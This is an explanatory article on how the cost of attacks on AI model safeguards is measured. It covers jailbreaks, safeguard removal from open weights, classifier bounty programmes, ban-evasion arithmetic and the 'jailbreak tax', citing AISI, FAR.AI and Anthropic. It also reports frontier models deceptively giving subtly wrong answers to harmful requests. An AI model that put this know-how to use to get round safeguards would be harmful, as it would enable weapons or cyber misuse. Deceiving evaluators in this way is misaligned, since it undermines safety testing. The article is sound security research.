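# Forecasting the cost of attacks on AI model safeguards

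## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the access an attacker has

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text, and some of what it learns would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some people attack those safeguards to get that help, while others, known as red-teamers, attack them with permission to test the system. Either kind of attack takes time, skill, money or computing power, and how much it takes affects whether a developer can responsibly release the model.

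According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025. The companies had tested the models and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Safeguards matter more for these models because earlier ones lacked the capability to give such help.

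### The layers of safeguard

One layer of safeguards is trained into the model itself. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. In refusal training, the developer adjusts them further, using examples and human ratings, until the model declines harmful requests. Most developers add adversarial training, in which they attack the model themselves and train it to resist the attacks they find. This works well against people who simply ask. But developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers and developers take turns. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusal training teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but, as O'Brien, a researcher who works on training data, points out, leaves that knowledge in the weights.

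A classifier flags harmful requests or answers, using either a separate AI system or the model's own internal state. Input classifiers examine the request, and output classifiers examine the reply. Internal classifiers read the numerical activity the model produces while it works, which takes little extra computing because that activity already exists. Bengio and colleagues, writing mostly about internal monitors for deception, judge that current versions are not robust enough.

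The best-known example comes from the AI developer Anthropic, which wrote a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language, used it to generate artificial training examples, and trained classifiers on them. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, from 86% to 4.4%. That rate is an average over a set of test attacks, and a patient attacker will look for the kinds that still succeed.

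Classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, and a user whose request falls inside it gets an answer from an older model instead. The company later moved the boundary for biology so that the classifier would trigger on many fewer benign requests. Harmless requests are even harder to separate from harmful ones in cybersecurity, because a defender looking for flaws in their own software asks much the same questions as an intruder. Classifiers also protect only the subjects they were built for, so a model with strong protection in biology may have little elsewhere.

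In account monitoring, the provider analyses past conversations for patterns of misuse and closes the accounts of people it judges malicious. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse stays hard to detect and that enforcement can hinder useful safety research. A ban cannot take back an answer already given, but it makes failed attempts more work for attackers, because one who is detected may have to start again under a new identity. Providers can also choose who gets an account. Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

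Filtering the training data differs from these safeguards because the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and co-authors from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, and trained language models on what remained. The models kept their general abilities, scored low on proxy tests of biological-threat knowledge, and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training designed to undo the filtering. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it withstands before the blocked capability returns.

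Filtering a dataset the size of the internet is expensive, filters make mistakes, and the method seems to suit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. Anyone who has both the weights and the missing data can also teach the model what it lacks. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses specialised biological models such as Evo 2, whose developers excluded the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. It concludes that such filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. In October 2026 AISI similarly found that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

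Developers stack these layers so that an attacker has to get past several at once, a practice known as defence in depth. The number of layers an attacker faces depends on the kind of access they have.

### Three levels of access

Most people use a model through an ordinary account, either in a chat application or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. Such a model is called hosted because its weights stay on the provider's servers. Every request passes through machines the provider controls, so every layer of safeguards can operate.

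Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a version of the model further on them, typically to teach it a house style or specialist vocabulary. The customer never holds the weights but can influence them, and refusal training exists only in the weights. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples and keep using classifiers and account monitoring with the altered version. Even so, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that may bring weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

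An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Attackers run the model on machines they control, so they can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and no provider sees their requests. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals. Filtering the training data is the only safeguard that stays with the weights and takes substantial work to undo. Some developers now rely on measures of this sort. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model would have the same access, probably to a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

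| | Ordinary account or API | Fine-tuning service | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Further training can erode it | Cheap to remove |
| Classifiers | Work | Work if the provider keeps them on | Attacker can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | Work | Work | Absent |
| Filtered training data | Works | Works until training restores the knowledge | Works until training restores the knowledge |
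| Repair after a break | Provider fixes it for everyone | Provider fixes it or withdraws the service | No way to reach existing copies |

The last row of the table matters most after release. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. Users had nothing to install, but the fix caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. A provider can also redesign its safeguards rather than block a single exploit, as Anthropic did with part of its defences after US and UK government testers found a universal jailbreak.

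None of this is possible once the weights are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private disks. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to switch to it.

### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or tasks, while a universal jailbreak works across most of the forbidden requests in a domain. Suppose a school uses an AI maths tutor that its developer has trained to give hints but never finished answers. One pupil finds a narrow jailbreak, a wording that makes the tutor solve question 7 on a particular worksheet. Another finds a universal jailbreak, an opening paragraph that produces finished answers to nearly any question on the syllabus, and shares it with the class. Neither jailbreak changes the tutor itself, and the developer can train the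 tutor, or a classifier that runs alongside it, to detect these jailbreaks.

Now suppose the tutor's weights are public and a pupil retrains a copy until it stops withholding answers. Changing a model's weights so that its safeguards no longer work is called safeguard removal. The pupil then needs no special wording, and the developer can't patch that copy. But if the developer had kept calculus out of the training data, someone would have to teach the tutor calculus before a jailbreak or safeguard removal could get a correct integral out of it.

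Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, describes a universal jailbreak as something like a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a real project needs. Davies distinguishes this from getting a chatbot to make one toxic remark, which is much easier.

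Testers define a "universal" attack differently, so an attack could meet one definition and fail another. AISI looks for attacks that get a model to provide forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires an attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic refers to unblocking "an entire class of harmful behaviors" and gives no figure.

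Headlines rarely distinguish narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reported that users had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks almost at once. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor and reached into the safety margin. It also says that in the Amazon case, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in rating the jailbreaks leniently, but FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 either. The two accounts are compatible, because users did get help within days that the safeguards were meant to block, but nobody had publicly shown a reusable jailbreak that worked across the whole domain.

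### Why cost became the measure

Experts have so far always managed to break a model's safeguards, so asking whether they can is no longer very informative. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The team was still succeeding in 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described it getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and presents its classifiers as a way to make jailbreaks costly and laborious to produce. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. A single break is therefore weak evidence about a hosted model's future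 security, and it is more useful to know how much the next one would cost.

Measuring the effort an attack takes distinguishes between systems that a yes-or-no test gives the same result, and it indicates who could carry out the attack. A teenager can carry out an attack that takes ten minutes with a published trick, but far fewer people can spend weeks of specialist labour inventing a new one. AISI measures effort in expert hours, which Davies calls "a pretty rough metric", and FAR.AI estimates it in dollars. The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 combines effort with consequences. Two of its four scores cover how far and how widely the jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, and the other two cover how hard the technique is to obtain and to turn into a working attack.

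AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems delay the day when a dangerous capability becomes cheap for malicious users. On this view, a safeguard that experts can break may still be worth having, because the delay gives governments and defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer.

The evidence so far suggests that models don't see through more tricks just because they are smarter, so general progress in AI is a poor guide to attack costs. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition, and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully accounted for robustness). Davies concedes that GPQA is an imperfect measure, but AISI's explanation is that safeguards are strong where a company has spent effort on them, which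 fits the rest of its testing.

That spending has been very uneven, which is why some measurements show attacks growing much harder since 2023 while others show them staying nearly free. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to break one leading model as they had needed for another released six months earlier. FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, if one existed. In the same tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also leading models, each took less than $300 to break. Safeguards on open-weight models can still be removed for very little money, and AISI found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

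## What the cost of an attack means

The cost of an attack is the least that a particular attacker should expect to spend to get a particular result from a particular system on a particular date. Changing any of these four changes the figure, sometimes a hundredfold, so "$300 to jailbreak" means little without them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) specifies the attacker and the attacker's goal for an imaginary developer. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The goal is to get answers to a set of harmful requests that specialists have chosen to represent one path to large-scale harm. Paid red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).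 A plot of requests fulfilled against time spent climbs steadily if a red-teamer breaks the requests one by one. If the red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak, the plot stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

The curve translates into a delay. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day, so an unprotected model would provide them in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 15 days, the attacker has all 60 answers on day 35 instead of day 20. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion. The formula assumes that the attacker asks the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real attacker might skip the questions the model blocks and look up the answers elsewhere.

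### What an attacker pays

The cost of an attack includes both labour and fees for using the model, and the fees can be much smaller than the labour cost. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in query fees, after months of research and development. If that work took 500 hours at $100 an hour (invented figures), the fees would be less than 1% of the total.

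How much an hour of work achieves also depends on the attacker's skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) compares 1,000 randomly assembled attacks with 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. About 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, compared with about 2% and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An unskilled attacker can therefore partly make up for a lack of skill by paying for more attempts, at least against a weakly defended model. Even the expert found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

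Computing is a separate cost when attackers run or retrain a model on machines they own or rent. Access covers what they need before they can start, such as attack software or an account that has passed an identity check. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so their estimates are useful for comparing models but leave out the cost of building those tools. Attackers also risk detection, and may lose an account or, if the provider calls the police, face much worse consequences.

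Converting hours, skill and fees into dollars is useful for comparing attacks, but the total doesn't show who could carry them out. A government can hire specialists at the market rate, while a novice with $30,000 may not find anyone willing to help with a weapon at any price. For the novice, 300 hours of expert work and $30,000 in fees are therefore not equivalent. Cost estimates are more informative when they list hours, skill and fees separately alongside the total.

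### Worse answers as a cost

A jailbroken model may also give worse answers than it would have given freely, which forces the attacker to ask again, check the results or fail. In April 2025 Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. Judging whether a set of weapon instructions is any good takes an expert, so they used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, or reworded school maths problems so that apples became bombs, and then jailbroke the models. The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

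tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals do not count as mistakes. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. An attack's success at getting past refusals was a poor predictor of how good the answers would be. In the Llama 3.1 family, the tax was about as high at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

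These results gave developers some comfort, since attackers who got through might still get poor help, but newer models have largely removed that comfort. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), with five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier work had relied on academic attacks. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost an average of 7.7%.

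| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

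Nearly two thirds of Opus's average loss comes from one benchmark, CloningScenarios, and the mean loss on the other four is about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from the same company, on all five.

An average over 28 jailbreaks also overstates how much accuracy a capable attacker would lose, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers and an attacker would use one that does. The automated attack that AISI reported in February got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on the three protected models. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack.

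The study has limitations. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models, on harmless questions. Multiple-choice tests also include the right answer among the options, which someone asking for open-ended instructions can't supply. In a preliminary trial where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, carrying out long biology tasks with tools, nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from under 2% to about 76%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to agents rather crudely, so a more careful attacker might lose less performance.

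Their advice concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. A developer writing one should not assume that jailbroken answers will be bad, and should discount the danger only after testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. For question-and-answer use of the strongest models, then, nearly all of the protection has to come from the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Timm and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, citing the study as evidence that the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase", but the agent trial doesn't support this.

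### Finding an attack and using it

Discovery cost is what it takes to find a working attack for the first time, and cost of use is what it takes to apply one that is already known. If discovery takes *D* and each answer takes *u*, someone who finds an attack and uses it for *n* answers spends *D* + *n* × *u*. For example, if finding a jailbreak takes 200 hours and each use takes six minutes, the finder spends 205 hours to get 50 answers, while a friend who receives the jailbreak spends five hours to get the same number.

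Part of the cost of discovering an attack comes from checking that it works reliably. FAR.AI estimates the discovery cost in dollars by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate attacks tried and the number of tests each candidate needs. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes about 100 tests to be confident that a candidate meets their threshold of success on 75% of requests. Attackers can save money by first screening candidates on a handful of requests.

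How many people must bear the discovery cost of a jailbreak depends on whether the person who finds it shares it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish on X, while those who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks sign agreements that forbid them to share their findings without consent. Others may sell to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, in which case one person's discovery serves the whole organisation. Where a market exists, its price limits the discovery cost, since no sensible attacker would spend more on finding a jailbreak than on buying one. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore buys up jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them.

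### Three costs that can move in different directions

Reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict one another, in large part because they refer to three different costs. Davies says that developers' launch documents, academic papers and social media posts "sort of point in different directions", and that Twitter makes everything look easy to break.

- The fixed-system cost is the cheapest known attack, at a given date, on one unchanged model and its safeguards.
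- The best-defended cost is the cheapest known attack on the best-protected model available at that date.
- The cheapest-route cost is the least an attacker must spend at that date to get a given harmful capability from any model at all.

A known method of searching for jailbreaks counts as a known attack, and its cost is the expected cost of the search. In the hypothetical example below, each figure is the amount an attacker starting from public knowledge would pay for 50 correct answers. All four models are capable of giving those answers, and wages and other prices stay constant.

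| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: hosted, never changed | $8,000 | $3,000 | $900 |
| Model B: hosted, released in year 2 | – | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Model C: hosted, released in year 3 | – | – | $60,000 |
| Model D: open-weight | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Fixed-system cost (model A) | $8,000 | $3,000 | $900 |
| Best-defended cost | $8,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Cheapest-route cost | $200 | $200 | $200 |

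Over the three years, the fixed-system cost falls by almost 90%, the best-defended cost rises more than sevenfold, and the cheapest-route cost stays the same. A journalist could therefore accurately report that jailbreaking had become much cheaper, become much more expensive, or not changed in cost, depending on the measure. Model B gets cheaper to attack after its release, just as model A does, and the best-defended cost rises only because model C replaces it as the best-defended model.

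The fixed-system cost normally cannot rise, because it is the cost of the cheapest known attack, and the list of known attacks grows over time. A newly discovered attack lowers the cost if it is cheaper than every attack on the list, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The cost can rise only if people lose an attack, for instance because its only author deletes it and nobody else can reproduce it, or if inputs such as wages, computing or accounts become more expensive. A confidentiality agreement keeps an attack off the public list, which may stop the public cost from falling but can't raise it. A patch doesn't raise the fixed-system cost either, because the patched system is a different system with its own list.

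Outsiders can seldom observe this on a hosted model, because providers keep changing their models. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues, for example, retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. The rule applies most cleanly to downloaded weights, because they stay the same. So once an open-weight model has a given capability, the cheapest route to that capability can cost no more than attacking that model, however much the defences on other models improve.

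A capability that has only just appeared has no such ceiling yet. In cybersecurity, the wait for a comparable open model is getting shorter. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. During that wait, attackers can still "shop around" among hosted models, as Timm and colleagues put it. How well that works depends on the subject. Using random search, they found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity and radiological and nuclear threats, but none in biology for any of the four flagship models.

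### Hard cases

If someone spends four months finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, the discovery cost is still four months, which is useful for estimating how long the next discovery will take. The fixed-system cost drops that day to the effort of copying and pasting, and it stays there for that version of the system even if the provider quickly patches the next one. Publication can also be partial. AISI described its automated attack in general terms but withheld some details and all the working text. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The cost of that partly known attack depends heavily on who is attempting it.

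An attacker who needs a single answer can use a narrow jailbreak that works once, without having to run 100 tests or succeed on three quarters of them. Their cost is the first point on the curve of requests against time, which may be far below the cost of the whole set. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. The cost of a universal jailbreak is a fair measure of protection for long projects, such as developing a weapon over months, but a poor one for a single software flaw that an intruder could exploit the same afternoon.

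Bans can add a lot of time to an attack that costs little in fees. AISI's $330 paid for about 660,000 queries, but AISI says it developed and used the attack on accounts exempt from bans, whereas ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. If the provider closed an account after every 2,000 such queries and each replacement took three hours to set up, the attacker would need 330 accounts and 990 hours, and the fees would hardly matter. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this time separately. Their main red team keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost them. A different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the main team's total for every ban. Testers cannot legally try stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save a criminal.

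The last case is an attacker who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Many published success rates count any answer that looks relevant and detailed as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated grader that splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and checks their order. On three of four benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled answers that had previously passed as successful jailbreaks. If wrong answers cost as much to obtain as right ones, each valid answer cost about 1.3 to 2 times what the older counts imply.

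That correction is enough for an expert, who can discard the bad answers and ask again. In AISI's tests on Anthropic's system, the average score on harmful questions was 68%, and the best of 50 attempts at each question averaged 80%. Only someone who can recognise the best attempt benefits from that improvement. A novice has to hire an expert, run experiments or guess. If a procedure has ten steps and each is right 90% of the time, the whole procedure is right only about 35% of the time.

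Some frontier models make the novice's position worse by answering harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong. Panfilov and colleagues (2026) documented this in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* and found that more capable models do it more convincingly. When Wu and colleagues collected 154 such answers, five existing grading methods classified between 57% and 96% of them as real jailbreaks. Their own grader, which used web search, classified 42% that way, though nobody had independently confirmed that every answer in the set was wrong. The study by Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, which would not have revealed this behaviour, so the loss of quality on harmful requests could be larger than they measured. A developer would be unwise to rely on this behaviour, because it varies unpredictably even within a model family.

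## Expert time and skill

Finding a new jailbreak mostly takes time, so the simplest way to measure the effort is to time an expert. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its December 2025 trends report gives how long its red team took to jailbreak several of them.

### AISI's timings

In the main comparison, AISI timed an expert looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness that still worked, and the attack got the model to comply with 98% of harmful requests. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours and required a complex new attack, which succeeded on 89% of requests. AISI links the improvement to safeguards that several companies had added, including better safety training, real-time classifiers and more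 effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

The factor of 40 compares two different tasks, because the expert looked up a public attack on the earlier model but invented one for the later model. The comparison is fair for an attacker who starts from public knowledge, since anyone could have copied the public attack. It doesn't show that inventing attacks became 40 times harder, because AISI doesn't report how long inventing one for the earlier model would take.

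AISI also compared providers, subjects and kinds of access. Attacks on the better-defended provider took several hours according to its report, and about five according to Davies.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Two recent models from different providers (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
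| One model, non-biological and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The gap between subjects on a single model exists because some safeguards cover only a narrow range of subjects. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Coverage can also be incomplete within a subject. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

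The open-weight model took about as long to break as the hosted model from the weaker provider. Keeping a model on its own servers lets a company defend it, but on these figures hosting added little protection when the company didn't do so.

These are very few measurements. AISI doesn't name the models, and the harder case took about five hours in three of the four comparisons, so those three may share a model. Each measured time also depends on the expert and on luck. A second expert might have broken the seven-hour model in three hours or in thirty, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

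The experts also improve. Davies says that over two years of testing, the team responded to defenders' progress with more sophisticated attacks. If the team became twice as fast in a year and a new model still took it seven hours to break, the previous year's team would have needed 14 hours. An increase in the hours required therefore tends to understate how much the defences have improved. For the same reason, a time measured in 2025 is a poor guide to how long an expert would need to break the same model today.

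The number of hours an attack takes also doesn't directly show how much harm it could do. AISI cautions that its success rates measure whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

AISI's list of the red team's publications up to November 2026 includes no new set of timings. The closest thing is The Star's report that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Requests outside biology had taken only 10 minutes in AISI's 2025 comparison, which suggests that at least one company had since extended serious protection to cybersecurity. The comparison is loose because the two tests involved different models and probably different standards of success.

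### Hours that end without a jailbreak

Developers publish red-teaming hours too, but their largest figures come from tests in which the attackers failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 per report for finding flaws in a prototype of its classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and keen newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

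Participants sent in 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unprotected model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports combined. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

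Some of these partial successes were weaker than they looked. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had benefited from a software error that let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. Attackers can get the same text by exploiting such an error as by defeating the classifier, so the cost of attacking a deployed system also depends on its ordinary software engineering.

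The prototype was also far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. But the participants had help that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again.

Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into short intervals, counted the intervals in which each person was active, and calibrated the total against a survey in which participants reported their own hours. Their average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's title refers only to "thousands" of hours. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the estimate too high.

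A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four more Anthropic systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first pairs a classifier for requests with a separate one for answers. The second, the "exchange" classifier, reads each answer together with the request that produced it. The third, a two-stage system, screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The fourth, the production system, does the same but uses the model's internal activity for the first stage. The tests used eight target questions this time. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

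| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | none in the bounty programme |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | none |

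Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. It refused only 0.05% of queries in real traffic in December 2025, so Anthropic no longer had to make its model nearly unusable to get a result like the prototype's.

The table makes the evidence that the production system is harder to break than its predecessors look stronger than it is. At the rate red-teamers found serious flaws in the system with separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 on average. If discoveries are random and independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments as testing went on, which may have affected how hard people tried.

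AISI's seven hours and Anthropic's 1,736 hours are different quantities, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. AISI measured the time until an expert succeeded, while Anthropic measured how long a group of people worked before the test stopped, without finding a universal jailbreak. The group might have found one an hour later or never, so Anthropic's figure is a censored observation, which gives only a lower limit on the time needed.

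The limit is easy to calculate under the strong assumption that every hour of work has the same small chance of success. If a jailbreak takes *T* hours on average, the chance of working *H* hours without finding one is e^(−*H*/*T*). That chance falls below 5% when *T* is less than about a third of *H*. An average below about 580 hours is therefore unlikely after 1,736 hours without a jailbreak, and an average below about 1,570 hours is unlikely after 4,720.

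But an hour of one person's work isn't equivalent to an hour of another's. The 4,720 hours spent on the prototype average about 26 per active participant. If a champion can finish a crossword in 40 hours, 183 ordinary solvers who try it for 26 hours each may spend nearly 4,800 hours without finishing, yet solving it still takes only 40 hours of a champion's time. Something similar happened with the two-stage system. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

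Hours to success can understate the effort an attack takes, because they leave out everyone who failed. The four people who fully broke the system with separate classifiers reported an average of 27 hours each. The paper gives no total for all the participants, but if they sent queries at the pace of those who later tested the production system, about 114 an hour, their 695,000 queries took roughly 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak. The 27-hour figure is more relevant to a developer worried about one talented attacker, while something closer to 1,500 hours is more relevant to one worried about a crowd of amateurs.

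### Ten hours or forty

People who accept these measurements still disagree about whether they indicate much protection. One such argument took place in February 2026 under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by Karnofsky (2026) defending a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. Karnofsky had led the work on the new version at Anthropic. The post counts jailbreak resistance as a partial success of the old version, which had pushed many departments to cooperate on classifiers that might otherwise have had a low priority, but Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

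One commenter disputed that it was a success, arguing that basically any model can be jailbroken with about 10 hours of effort, a tiny fraction of the time it takes to build a biological weapon. The commenter put the chance that jailbreaking would remain "at most a moderate obstacle" at 75% or more, but admitted they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The 10 hours referred to narrow jailbreaks. The commenter accepted that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak, and reasoned that if one were easy to find, someone would have posted it for everyone else to paste in. But an attacker with a particular project needs answers on a particular topic, and the commenter thought anyone who tried moderately hard could get them.

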